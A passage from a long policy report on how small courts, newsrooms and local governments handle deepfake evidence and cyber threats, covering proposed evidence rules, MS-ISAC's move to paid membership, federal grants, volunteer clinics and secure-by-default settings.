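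The survey is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts challenges and so would miss a deepfake that nobody questioned. It left out state courts, which hear nearly all family cases. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who told Law.com that such cases have become a hotbed for fabricated images.

For the federal courts alone, waiting is defensible. The committee has a draft ready and hopes to adopt it without delay if the need arises. But Rule 707 was open for public comment for six months and then sent back for revision, so adopting the draft may still take years. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, estimated in 2024 that judges would not get the tools they need for three to five years, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*.

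Judges are divided on whether to amend the rules. Of those who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 55% wanted amendments, compared with five of the 15 (33%) who had. Fifteen judges are too few to show that experience makes judges less worried.

### Who can afford to prove that a recording is real

A new rule would mostly determine which party has to find an expert, without providing one to a small court. Some parties can find an expert much more easily than others.

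In *DeMissie v. Ford*, the plaintiff, who had clashed with a Las Vegas casino's security guards, said that the footage contained words he had never said. His only evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the footage and his own belief that it had been altered. The casino produced a forensic analyst's report, and the police produced a sworn statement from the person who runs their video system. The judge watched the video, found no sign of alteration and rejected the claim, probably rightly. Unlike the casino, a tenant who has recorded her landlord's threats probably can't commission a forensic report when she needs one.

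Capra has suggested eight facts that could support a challenge under Rule 901(c), including missing metadata, unexplained edits, the absence of the original file and gaps in the record of who has held it. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. The rest concern the file's history and other circumstances.

That is sensible if nobody can spot a good fake by looking, but it favours whoever keeps good records. The tenant may have sent the recording to a friend through a messaging app, which can strip the metadata, and then lost the phone. Her genuine recording would show several of the listed warning signs, while the landlord's security company could produce a complete history of its footage. A judge could reduce the unfairness by treating missing metadata as a reason to ask questions and giving weight to other evidence, such as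 a neighbour who heard the threats.

### What the states have done

Most disputes involving ordinary people reach state courts, and some states have acted sooner. A 2025 Louisiana law requires attorneys to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it. This adds little work for the courts, because the checking is done by someone who has met the client and can ask to see the original phone. But the duty applies only to attorneys, so it would not have stopped the Mendones, who had no attorney.

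Utah instead followed the federal proposals. The Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) shows that the committee was discussing its own versions of Rules 707 and 901 in January 2025. If many states are waiting for a federal text to copy, as DiMaggio and Powell's account of imitation would predict, shelving that text will delay them too.

Guidance can reach judges faster than rules can. The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state judges and court staff, has published short reference cards for judges to use in court. The cards suggest asking where a suspicious item came from, who has had access to it, whether anyone has altered it and what other evidence supports it. Judges in even the smallest courts can ask these questions without software. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, updated its own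 guidance in October 2026 to cover deepfakes (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*).

Guidance is also easy to ignore because judges don't have to read it, and a reference card can't change the standard for admitting a recording. Yew, who commented on the two kinds of false claim, says that courts have issued guidance faster than they have built the infrastructure to support it.

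### Are judges ready?

The surveys cover judges' use of AI more than their ability to deal with fakes. Researchers from Northwestern University and the New York City Bar Association invited 502 federal judges to a survey in December 2025, and 112 replied, according to Northwestern's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). More than 60% of respondents had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, Bloomberg Government reports in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Judges interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, so the figures for all federal judges may be lower.

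Familiarity with AI tools might help judges a little. Under Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity, a judge who has used these tools should understand a warning about them more easily. But judges mostly use AI for legal research, which doesn't teach them to recognise a cloned voice.

State courts appear to have had less preparation. In a 2025 survey of state court judges and staff by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts, about three quarters said their court had provided no AI training. Such training would also cover chatbots and legal research, so even courts that offer it may not teach anyone how to question whether a video is authentic.

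In the Federal Judicial Center's survey, 82% of judges who had never faced a challenge said they would require some initial showing from the challenger before inquiring further. Of those who described what they would require, about 42% wanted at least minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and 35% would accept an argument that explained the suspicion. Only 3% mentioned expert evidence. Of the judges who answered from experience, eight had required an initial showing and nine had not. A litigant's chance of getting a recording examined may therefore depend on which judge hears the case.

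### Small newsrooms

An editor who receives a doubtful recording can't order anyone to hand over a phone or put the sender under oath, as a judge can. Unlike a judge, though, she doesn't have to decide whether the recording is genuine. A newspaper can hold the story for a day, or report that a recording is circulating that the paper hasn't been able to verify. Both are safer than guessing, but a rival may publish during the delay, and reporting on the recording repeats the allegation.

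The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity that supports independent media, surveyed more than 200 journalists in over 70 countries of the Global South and emerging economies for *Journalism in the AI Era* (2025). More than 80% used AI tools in their work, but only 13% said their newsroom had an official AI policy. The sample was not random, and journalists who use AI may have been more willing to respond.

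An AI policy is also a poor measure of a newsroom's ability to verify a video, because most of these policies cover what staff may write with AI, not how they should treat material from outside. The British survey's question about AI had the same weakness. A better question would be what the newsroom did with the last suspicious recording it received, and who handled it.

Much of that work requires patience more than technology. A reporter can ask for the original file, search for older copies of an image, compare a street with satellite pictures and call the people shown. Free tools help with some of this, but each check takes time, and a newsroom of four people also has to cover routine events such as council meetings. The New York ruling is a reminder that matching the background is not enough, because a forger can alter footage of a real street. Finding the person who filmed it, or a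 second person who filmed the same event, provides much better evidence.

### When a newsroom needs an expert

These checks don't work on some recordings. An anonymous audio clip has no visible street to compare, and the person who leaked it may have good reason to stay hidden. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, set up its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force for such cases. It passes suspicious material from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic specialists, who examine it for free.

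In an early case, from April 2023, two audio clips appeared in which Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, a minister in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. He said the clips were fabricated. The news site Rest of World had specialists test them through WITNESS's network. The specialists judged one clip to be authentic but could not tell whether the other had been altered.

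Without that help, a local newspaper would have had to choose between the minister's word and an anonymous recording. The verdict on the second clip weakened his denial. But Rest of World published the results in July, long after most outlets had to decide what to print. An expert service like this can correct the record, but not always in time for a deadline. It also has too few specialists to take every request, and newsrooms can only ask for help if they know it exists.

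WITNESS has also found that detectors work worse for the newsrooms that most need them. Developers train many of the tools on clear recordings and widely spoken languages. A journalist in a small country may have a noisy clip in a local language that has passed through several phones, each of which compressed it further. The software could then flag the clip because of the compression rather than any manipulation, and the journalist has no way to tell which.

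Wider access to the best detectors would help, but if anyone can use a detector, forgers can test their fakes against it before releasing them. Developers therefore have a security reason, as well as a commercial one, to restrict access. When they limit it to trusted organisations, they usually choose large, well-known ones. A developer could instead give access to a service like WITNESS's, which would check requests on behalf of newsrooms too small for the developer to vet.

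Free services can also disappear. TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit, offered journalists free detection during the 2024 American election and closed in January 2025. It published its software, but a newsroom would need an engineer to run and update it.

### Late for different reasons

A trial judge who is convinced that deepfakes are dangerous still can't rewrite the standard for admitting evidence. Rule-makers have to change it, or an appeal court has to interpret it. An appeal usually requires a litigant who suspected a fake, objected in time and could afford to appeal, so fakes that fool everyone don't lead to precedents. The process is deliberately slow because a bad rule of evidence could affect thousands of trials.

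A rule change, however, applies to every court under that rule, including the smallest. Rogers's warning about decisions imposed from above still holds, because a judge without an expert might follow both steps of Rule 901(c) and have to guess anyway.

An editor can start asking for original files immediately, without anyone's permission, but she lacks staff time and money for outside help. Her decision applies only to her own newsroom, so each newsroom has to learn to do this separately, often by publishing a fake. Small newspapers need someone they can call for help who will answer before the deadline. To move faster, a court system needs rule-makers who are willing to act on limited evidence.

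## Getting warnings and help to small institutions

For more than twenty years, American towns and counties could call experts at MS-ISAC, a free service run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. Small newspapers mostly lack a service like this. The federal government paid for much of MS-ISAC, but that funding stopped in 2025, and by mid-June 2026 the service had lost about 70% of its members, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026).

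Outside bodies can send a small institution information, people or money. These help at different steps between a warning and a working defence, but with any of them the institution still has to do some of the work.

| Route | Steps it helps most | What the institution still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing centre | Hearing of the threat; being able to respond | A fee, and somebody to read the alerts |
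| Government grant | Being able to respond | An application, often part of the cost, and money when the grant ends |
| Volunteers and student clinics | Believing that the threat applies; being able to respond | Somebody to carry on afterwards |
| Written guidance | Hearing of the threat; acting, if the instructions are short | Time, and enough knowledge to follow it |
| Trusted local messenger | Believing that the threat applies | Money, skill and authority |
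| Help at the moment of need | Acting | Knowing whom to ask |

### MS-ISAC starts to charge

The Department of Homeland Security had agreed to pay MS-ISAC $48.5 million a year. In early 2025 the Trump administration withdrew about $11 million, calling much of the work redundant, and let the rest expire on 30 September. Robert Beach, a city technology chief who sits on MS-ISAC's executive committee, told Cybersecurity Dive that more than 90% of the state and local threat information that CISA distributes came from MS-ISAC.

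The Center for Internet Security introduced a paid membership in June 2025 and raised the prices when the federal money ran out. The lowest fee, for members with budgets under $25 million, went up by $500 to $1,495 a year. Membership covers threat warnings, help during an incident, sensors that detect intruders and a filter that blocks known malicious websites. Software that monitors individual computers costs extra. A county with a $20 million budget could easily afford the fee, but an organisation with the $2,000 in Nather's survey would spend about three quarters of it on membership.

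MS-ISAC had 18,574 members on the day the funding ended, including all 56 states and territories. In mid-June 2026 it had 5,618: 21 states, two territories, about 2,700 local bodies and another 2,895 that belonged because their state had paid for them. Fifteen states were buying membership for all their localities, up from the eleven reported in February in the Center for Internet Security's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026).

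Slightly more than half of the remaining local members therefore depend on a decision by their state government. Such decisions can spread a measure quickly, as Rogers would expect, but towns also had a reason to wait for them. In 2025, many told MS-ISAC that they wanted to see whether their state would pay. Beach urged them to join at once, because MS-ISAC would refund them if the state did pay.

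Price was never the only obstacle to joining. Even when membership was free, at most about a fifth of the country's roughly 90,000 local governments were members. The 15 paying states have an average of 193 local members each, although a typical state has well over a thousand local governments. Unless the count leaves out localities that are covered but inactive, most of those entitled to join free have not joined.

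The Center for Internet Security also offers free or cheaper membership to local governments that can show severe financial constraints. Of the 1,592 members in the lowest price tier, 254 (16%) receive this help. The figure covers only current members, so it doesn't show how many small towns left without asking for a discount. Beach expected the governments that most needed MS-ISAC to find it hardest to pay.

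### Success or collapse?

John Gilligan, the president of the Center for Internet Security, calls it a "huge success" that MS-ISAC kept almost half of its state members at such short notice. In *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (Kizzee, 2026), the centre presents passing 5,000 members as growth. This is accurate if the count starts from zero under the paid model, but about 13,000 organisations have left since September 2025.

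Gilligan also maintains that the threat information is as good as before. MS-ISAC still collects data from roughly 400,000 computers and other devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, only slightly fewer than before. That is reassuring for members, whose warnings depend on the data, but not for a town that no longer gets the warnings. Still, if 70% of members can leave while the data barely shrinks, many of those who left were probably not using the monitoring services.

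Kentucky left by choice, after reviewing its own security programmes and deciding that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment". A state with its own security team may well be right, because it can get warnings elsewhere and has people to act on them. Whether the decision was also right for Kentucky's towns depends on how many of them the state's programmes reach. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its technology agency says that nearly 500 local bodies lost "a shared operating picture" as a result.

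The June count may already be out of date, because many state budgets begin on 1 July and the Center for Internet Security hoped more of them would include the fee.

### What a lapsed member loses

Organisations whose membership formally ended did not necessarily lose their protection on 1 October 2025. Gilligan promised to keep essential services running for a month or two, and by the following June thousands of organisations had neither paid nor cancelled. The centre had only recently begun to remove them, starting with those that used few services and so had little to lose.

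Some help remains free. In Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), Carlos Kizzee, who runs membership strategy at MS-ISAC, says he wants to offer a basic connection to any organisation, member or not, though he is still working out the details. Help Net Security's *CISA says it will fill the gap* lists the federal government's offer, which includes phishing assessments, regional advisers, regular calls for security staff and tools for managing software flaws. CISA (2025) describes the change as a way to strengthen accountability and help local partners defend themselves, but one of its employees told Cybersecurity Dive that it had "nothing new" to make up for the loss in the near term. The agency was also short of people after cuts to nearly a third of its staff, and in November 2026 it was looking to hire again.

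A member that used the services has more to lose by leaving, above all someone to call during an attack. Insurers also consider membership, so leaving may raise the price of a policy. Even members that stay get less personal attention, because MS-ISAC has cut staff. An employee used to welcome new members, who now take a self-guided tour of a website. Cohen and Levinthal's theory suggests that losing this help will matter most to institutions with little security knowledge, which may not know which services to switch on.

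Researchers can't tell from the membership figures whether attacks on former members have become more damaging. Comparing towns that left with towns that stayed would be misleading, because those that stayed probably had more money and took security more seriously. It might be fairer to compare localities in Washington State with similar towns in a state that kept paying, because Washington's localities lost their statewide membership due to the state's deficit, not because of anything they had done.

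### A billion dollars for state and local security

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program addresses the lack of money directly. Congress created it in the 2021 infrastructure law with $1 billion over four years, and SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) reports that states must devote at least 80% of what they receive to local governments. Divided equally among 90,000 local governments, that share would come to about $2,200 each a year, close to the sum in Nather's survey. The money buys more when a state purchases one service for hundreds of towns, which the 80% rule has encouraged many states to do.

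Recipients also have to pay part of the cost. The 2021 law set their share of a typical project at 10% in the first year, rising by ten points a year to 40% in the fourth. Matching rules are meant to ensure that recipients care about what they buy, but they also exclude those that can't afford to contribute. An official in North Dakota told StateScoop that participation had been "very good" but that the rising match had made it untenable for many local governments.

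North Dakota used some of its money to assess how well local governments were protected. *Support continuing appropriations*, from the National Association of Counties, credits the programme with raising minimum standards and improving state security plans. Assessments and plans help an institution work out what it needs, but somebody still has to install it. Those who praise the programme mostly represent governments that receive the money. They know what it paid for, but their praise doesn't show how many attacks it prevented.

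In August 2025, the Department of Homeland Security barred recipients from using the programme's grants for MS-ISAC membership, which many towns had just lost. The full ban lasted for most of the programme's last year of funding. StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can’t be used on ‘bundled’ services* reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which administers the grants, narrowed it on 16 June 2026. Recipients could then buy individual MS-ISAC services but not a membership that bundled them, because FEMA could not tell whether the cost of each part was reasonable.

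That rule makes sense for auditing but is awkward for a town clerk. With a bundle, she doesn't have to decide which services she needs and follow federal purchasing rules for each. Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding* (2026) advises members to talk to their procurement staff early, but this only helps members that have such staff. The centre has apparently won a further concession since then. Its undated press release, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, announces that grants can now go towards membership as well.

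FEMA's bulletin also dropped the requirement for grant recipients to complete the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review. This saves small offices a long questionnaire, but it will make progress harder to measure because the governments with the least time for security are likely to stop answering first.

### Is the grant programme still alive?

The programme's legal authority first lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026, but StateTech's *Congress revives state and local cyber grants* (2025) notes that the deal included no new money. Morris reports in *Congress Extends Expired Cyber Laws in New Government Spending Deal* that a larger spending bill then extended it to 30 September 2026.

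The grant programme has probably lapsed again. The federal government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of that law, *Division A*, lists an extension for the law that protects companies when they share information about attacks, but none for the grant programme. A general clause does continue the funding and authorities in the 2026 spending acts, so one could argue that the programme has not lapsed.

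A lapse doesn't stop money that Congress has already provided. On 17 August 2026, Wisconsin opened applications for federal grants to public bodies at risk because of old or failing equipment, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Federal Grant Opportunity Open for Wisconsin Communities Facing Cybersecurity Risks*. The attack on Washburn County, also in Wisconsin, came eleven days earlier. FEMA is also paying for training. A centre at the University of Texas at San Antonio will receive $7.6 million to help states, localities, tribes and territories prepare for attacks, according to *Grant Helps Users Prepare for Cyber Events* (gHale, 2026).

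The House of Representatives passed the PILLAR Act in November 2025, which would renew the programme until 2033 and stabilise the matching rates. Government Technology's *Congress Moves to Revive State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program* notes that it specifies no funding amount. The bill then stalled in the Senate, according to Quinlan's *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* (2026). State and local associations have asked for $300 million for one year, and officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal in November, citing faster attacks that use AI (StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026)).

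Their prospects have improved since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Bennie Thompson, who is set to chair the House Homeland Security Committee, says in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) that extending the programme is a priority. But a county that wants to sign a three-year monitoring contract can't rely on a programme that has moved from one deadline to the next for the past year. This uncertainty does the most damage at the fifth step, keeping a measure going.

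### Volunteers and student clinics

Many institutions would rather have a capable person's help for a week than a grant, because applying for a grant itself takes a capable person. In a university cybersecurity clinic, students supervised by a teacher help a local organisation for free, usually for a term. They typically interview the staff, look at the most important accounts and devices, rank the weaknesses they find and leave written recommendations. Some clinics also help carry these out.

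A visit like this is most useful at the second and third steps. When a student shows a charity's director that three former employees still have access to its donor list, that is much harder to dismiss as somebody else's problem than a national alert about criminals stealing passwords.

The Cyber Resilience Corps, led by the University of California, Berkeley, and the CyberPeace Institute, wants to connect and expand such volunteer efforts. According to CyberScoop, the Corps's report calls the current volunteer system a patchwork. Volunteers don't know who else is working nearby, and Ann Cleaveland of Berkeley says that "organizations in need don't know how to find us". Like anyone else offering help, volunteers first need institutions to hear of them. The Corps has set up a website to help with this, but institutions already looking for help will find it most easily.

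Volunteers also can't reach many institutions. Suppose a clinic has 20 students who work in teams of four and take new clients twice a year. It would help ten organisations annually, and 50 such clinics would help 500. At that rate, they would need 180 years to help every American local government once, even if they helped no hospitals or charities. Clinics would therefore do best to seek out the neediest clients instead of choosing among those who apply.

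The benefit may not last either. Multi-factor authentication stays on until someone turns it off, but an incident response plan written by a student may go unread while the telephone numbers in it go out of date. Students also graduate, so a client with a question in July may find nobody to answer it. The Corps's report recommends that volunteers build expertise that remains in the community after a single engagement. A return visit six months later would help, as would training one employee to do each task before the team leaves.

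Volunteers need access to the systems of the institutions they help, and a criminal could pose as a volunteer to get it. A human rights group can't give its list of witnesses even to a well-meaning stranger. Universities and established organisations can vet volunteers before sending them, which individual volunteers can't do for themselves.

Similar help exists outside the United States. The CyberPeace Institute, in Geneva, matches company employees with NGOs for tasks that may take only a few hours. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre offered small charities and legal-aid firms about 20 hours of free expert support to meet the Cyber Essentials standard. The British offer had a clear finishing point, since an assessor has to confirm that the standard's five kinds of control are in place before issuing a certificate. The certificate expires after a year, so an organisation that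 wants to keep it has to check its defences again.

Counting visits or surveying client satisfaction can't show that volunteers make institutions safer. The Corps's report, by Powazek and Menna, draws many of its insights from conversations with people who run and fund volunteer efforts, so it is better evidence of what volunteers need than of what clients gain. A clinic with more applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and check a year later whether those chosen were more likely than the rest to have working backups and multi-factor authentication. This would require little beyond a second round of visits, which would also show which protections had lapsed.

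DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer group that grew out of the DEF CON hacker conference, began by pairing volunteers with small water utilities. Geller (2026) reports in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* that the group now plans to pay security companies to do this work. Volunteers can make quick fixes, such as replacing a weak password, but they can't monitor a network every night. The group is asking charities for the money, and its founder thinks the federal government will ultimately have to step in.

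### Shorter instructions, in order

MS-ISAC asked speakers at its 2026 summit for practical advice, and Kizzee counts 111 "high-priority steps" in what they offered, which he calls achievable. At half a day each, they would occupy a county's only IT employee for about 11 weeks. No single office is supposed to do them all, and the 746 people who registered presumably included specialists from large state agencies, but a small office still has to choose which steps to take. If it had time for five and picked them at random, it would have a 4.5% chance of including the most valuable one.

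Offices probably start with whatever is easiest or most familiar, which may not be what protects them best. If the list is ordered by importance, an office that works from the top and stops after two items has still done the two that matter most.

Australia's cyber agency has shortened its security advice in stages. It describes 37 ways to reduce the risk of an attack and recommends eight of them, the Essential Eight, as a baseline. Some of the eight, such as controlling which programs may run on each computer, are still too difficult for an office with no IT staff. For small businesses, the agency recommends starting with multi-factor authentication, software updates and data backups.

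A short list leaves things out, which is the main objection to it. None of those three steps would have stopped the fraud in Warren County, where nobody broke into anything. A hospital also needs advice on old scanners, and a newsroom needs advice on protecting its sources. These gaps are a reason to write a separate short list for each kind of reader rather than one long list for everybody. A treasurer's list should begin with the call-back check, which an IT employee's list might not include.

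Some indirect evidence favors short guidance. At UC San Diego Health, most employees spent less than a minute on a phishing lesson, so a longer lesson would not have helped them. The British survey showed how often official guidance leads to no action, but it did not compare long guidance with short. A state could run a simple, direct test by sending half of its towns a full manual and the other half a single page, then checking three months later which half had made more changes.

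### The right messenger at the right moment

The same advice can have more effect when it comes from somebody the reader knows, as it did for Ryan and Gross's farmers. Beach makes a similar point about security, calling MS-ISAC a trusted partner, "whereas the federal government may not [always] be as well received". For a small town, the messenger might be the county's association of clerks, the town's bank or the contractor who looks after its computers.

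Contractors look particularly promising as a way to reach small institutions. Many of the smallest British businesses have an outside security provider, while hardly any business names the National Cyber Security Centre as a source of advice. If an agency persuades one contractor with 40 clients to change its standard settings, it can affect 40 offices even if none of them reads a bulletin. But contractors may recommend whatever they sell, and they have little to gain from telling clients to phone their suppliers. Local messengers can also pass on mistakes, so they need a reliable source of information.

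Criminals can easily use AI to imitate a trusted messenger, for example by writing a convincing alert that seems to come from the state and asks the reader to log in. Genuine warnings should therefore work without a link, by telling people to open a setting they already have or call a number they already use.

Timing can matter as much as trust. The Water Watch Center opened in August 2026, after attacks with links to Iran had hit American water utilities. By late November, more than 100 water systems in 26 states had contacted it, according to Teale (2026) in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*. This looks like an example of Rogers's cue-to-action, since the utilities had been able to read warnings for years. The response is still small, as the country has roughly 50,000 community water systems. The systems that contacted the center may have been the most worried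 rather than the most exposed, and contacting it does not mean their security has been fixed.

Staff need a warning about payment fraud when somebody asks to change a supplier's bank details, before any money has gone. Peckham's letter reached Warren County about four months before the fraudulent form did, so even an employee who had read it might have forgotten it. The county could instead put the warning on the form its staff process, with space to record the number they rang, where they found it and who answered. The treasurer's office would then see the warning with every request to change bank details, whether or not anyone had passed on the letter.

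Staff eventually stop noticing printed reminders, as they do alerts. A blank space for a name and number is harder to ignore, especially if the payment software won't accept the new account until somebody fills it in. An employee in a hurry could still make them up, so the second approver should occasionally call the supplier as well.

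## Protection that needs little local expertise

Payment software can refuse a new bank account until a clerk logs a verification call, so the treasurer's office doesn't have to remember to make one. Other protections can come from outside the institution. An email provider can turn on a second login step, a state can monitor a town's network at night, and a law can require software companies to sell safer products. These protections still take work, but one company or agency can do it for thousands of customers.

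### Settings that are already on

A secure default is a protective setting that is on unless the user turns it off. It works because most people leave settings as they find them. If multi-factor authentication is on by default, a clerk who would never have set it up will probably leave it on.

Since late 2019 Microsoft has given new business customers a group of settings that make every user register for multi-factor authentication and block older ways of signing in that can't support it. The company reported in May 2022 that 30 million organisations used these settings, and that criminals broke into them 80% less often than into its customers overall. This comparison doesn't prove that the settings caused the difference. Many of the 30 million were presumably new and small, so criminals may have had less interest in them to begin with.

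In 2021 Google enrolled about 150 million individual users in a second login step without waiting for them to ask, and it reported that break-ins to their accounts then fell by half. Google chose accounts that already had a backup such as a phone number, so it left out the people who would have been hardest to enrol. In 2023 GitHub, a site where programmers share code, went further and required selected contributors to use a second step. About 95% complied, but GitHub could restrict the accounts of those who refused.

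Security defaults fail when they get in the way of work. Suppose an old office scanner emails documents using only a password. A new default blocks password-only sign-in, so the administrator turns it off for everyone to get the scanner working again. Staff who lose the phones they use to sign in also need somebody to let them back in. A provider can protect only the systems it runs, so an email company's defaults don't protect a county's own tax software.

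Suppliers also choose defaults for commercial reasons, and institutions that leave safe settings on out of inertia will leave risky ones on too. In NASCIO and Deloitte's survey, state security chiefs complained that companies were switching on AI features in products agencies already used, before the state had assessed the risks. Staff might then enter personal information into a feature nobody had approved.

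Banks can build a similar check into payments. In 2020, large British banks began comparing the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account, and European Union rules have required banks in the euro area to do the same since October 2025. American banks can generally process a transfer by account number alone. A mismatched name would have given Warren County's staff a specific reason to stop, unless the fraudster had opened the account under a name like Peckham's.

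### Six breaches or 22

A weak protection that nearly everyone has can prevent more harm than a strong one that few people adopt. Suppose that 1,000 institutions each have a 10% chance of a breach in a given year, so that about 100 suffer one. The number of breaches a measure prevents is

institutions × yearly risk × share protected × reduction in risk

If 12% of the institutions follow a piece of guidance that halves their risk, it prevents six breaches:

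1,000 × 0.10 × 0.12 × 0.50 = 6

If 90% keep a default that cuts risk by only a quarter, it prevents about 22:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5

All of these figures are invented, so it is worth asking how wrong each would have to be for guidance to do as well.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Value at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Share that follow the guidance | 12% | 45% |
| Share that keep the default | 90% | 24% |
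| Default's reduction in risk | 25% | 6.7% |

Making the guidance more effective would not be enough, because even if it prevented every breach among the institutions that followed it, it would prevent only 12 breaches.

The default loses most of its value if institutions already have the protection. In the British survey, 43% of micro businesses required multi-factor authentication. At that rate, the default would prevent about 13 additional breaches here. It would prevent fewer breaches than the guidance only if more than 73% of institutions were already protected.

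The calculation also assumes that every institution faces the same risk. The 100 institutions that turn the default off may have the oldest equipment and face the highest risk. If they accounted for 80 of the 100 breaches, the default would prevent only five. This example is extreme, but it shows why a provider should find out which institutions opt out and why.

If a second login step makes stolen passwords less useful, criminals may switch to fraudulent phone calls, and the 25% reduction would then shrink. Guidance on call-back checks might well prevent more losses from those calls than any login setting.

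### Updates that install themselves

Automatic updates suit a small office because the software's maker tests the fix, sends it out and installs it overnight. They matter more as AI shortens the time criminals need to exploit a published flaw. But if the maker releases a faulty update, the office gets that automatically too.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations, and technicians had to repair many machines one at a time. A town with a single IT employee recovers slowly from an accident like this. Software makers can limit the damage by sending each update to a small share of customers first and checking for problems before sending it to the rest.

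Attackers can use the same channel. ITIF describes how Russian operatives hid malicious code in routine updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software manages IT systems. This put customers who updated promptly at risk. The compromise affected more than 18,000 organisations, although the intruders are known to have exploited only about a hundred of them.

A supplier can also lose all its customers' data at once. A 2025 breach at PowerSchool, which keeps records for schools, exposed information on about 62 million students and 9.6 million teachers, and no single school district could have prevented it.

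In the example of the 1,000 institutions, the default prevents 16.5 more breaches a year than guidance does. It would lose that advantage if the provider failed badly enough to expose all 900 of its customers about once every 50 years. A careful institution might reasonably worry about that, because nobody knows the true rate, but most supplier failures expose only some customers.

An institution that runs software on its own servers still depends on the vendor. In 2025 Chinese state-backed groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents, and ITIF reports that more than 1,100 servers belonging to state and local governments, colleges and schools were affected. The flaws were in the version that customers run themselves, and Microsoft said the version it hosts was not vulnerable. Institutions running their own copy needed a patch from Microsoft and also had to install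 it.

### Blocking known harmful addresses

When someone clicks a link, the computer looks up the site's numerical address in an online directory. A filtering service replaces the usual directory with one that returns no address for sites on a list of known threats, so the page doesn't open. An office can often turn this on by changing one router setting. The filter can also stop malicious software already on a computer from contacting its operator. MS-ISAC includes such a filter in its paid membership.

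In 2019 the Global Cyber Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes these filters, estimated that they could have helped prevent about a third of the breaches it examined. Because the group did not measure this effect, the figure is best read as an upper limit.

The list can contain only addresses that somebody has already identified. AI makes it easy to produce a new fraudulent site for each group of victims, so criminals may have finished using an address before it reaches the list. They can also put a harmful file on a popular file-sharing service that no filter could sensibly block. Phones usually lose the protection when they leave the office Wi-Fi, and the filter can't stop fraudulent calls because they don't need a web address.

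Someone also has to step in when the filter blocks a site that staff need. A reporter investigating online scams needs to open blocked sites, and a four-person newsroom may not know who can make an exception.

### A state that watches for its towns

A state can monitor local networks from one centre, so towns don't need their own staff to do it. Sensors on a town's computers send records of unusual activity to the centre, where analysts work day and night. Security officials use the term "whole-of-state" for the broader approach of a state helping bodies outside its own government.

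It is still uncommon. Roughly a fifth of the chiefs in NASCIO and Deloitte's study, or about ten, said their states were fully or partly moving ahead with it. One described a centre that serves every city, county, school district and state agency. Another said their state had no such centre even for itself and paid companies to do the work. Several credited federal grants with getting local governments involved, and doubts about whether Congress would renew the grants may have made other states hesitate.

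Some of these programmes are voluntary, so a town still has to hear of the service and sign up. Several chiefs who favoured the idea had not worked out how to pay for it.

Monitoring also does little good at night if nobody in the town answers the phone. The state could disconnect an infected computer itself, but its analysts might not know that the computer dispatches ambulances. The town and the state can list beforehand which machines analysts may disconnect and which they must ask about first.

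NASCIO and Deloitte found that many local governments welcome help, especially if the state pays, while others want to keep their independence. This reluctance can be reasonable, since a county prosecutor may be investigating state officials, and a judge may not want the executive branch to see which records the court is opening. A state could reassure them by collecting only security records, publishing rules on who may read them and letting members leave.

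Government network monitoring is unsuitable for newsrooms and many human rights groups because it could reveal their sources. These institutions need a university, a foundation or a private company to monitor their networks instead, and they usually have to find the money themselves.

Central monitoring also gives criminals a more valuable target, since an intruder in the state's centre might reach every town connected to it. The state has to protect the centre much better than any one town could protect itself, or the arrangement makes everybody less safe.

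### Duties on suppliers

A legislature can persuade a software company to change its product when a town of 3,000 people can't. ITIF recommends minimum security standards for the technology governments buy and vendor liability, which would make insecure products more expensive for the companies that sell them. It also favours joint purchasing, which lowers prices and would let hundreds of towns make the same demands in one contract.

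The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to make products secure by default. It requires most products with digital parts to be sold with secure settings. Manufacturers must also provide security updates, usually for at least five years, and turn on automatic updates by default where practical. Most of these requirements are due to apply from December 2027. American towns may benefit too, if companies find it cheaper to sell one version everywhere.

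The law will help hospitals less, because it leaves medical devices to separate rules. It also applies mainly to new products, so a county can keep running its old tax program for as long as it still works. Some makers may raise their prices or abandon products with few customers. A court might need specialised software that only two small companies sell, and it would be worse off if one of them stopped selling it.

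Liability depends on who caused a breach, which is difficult to determine. If a clinic turned off a default setting to get its scanner working, the maker will blame the clinic. A legislature could resolve many of these disputes by making companies responsible for the settings they ship and customers responsible for the ones they change.

### Laws that institutions can't afford to obey

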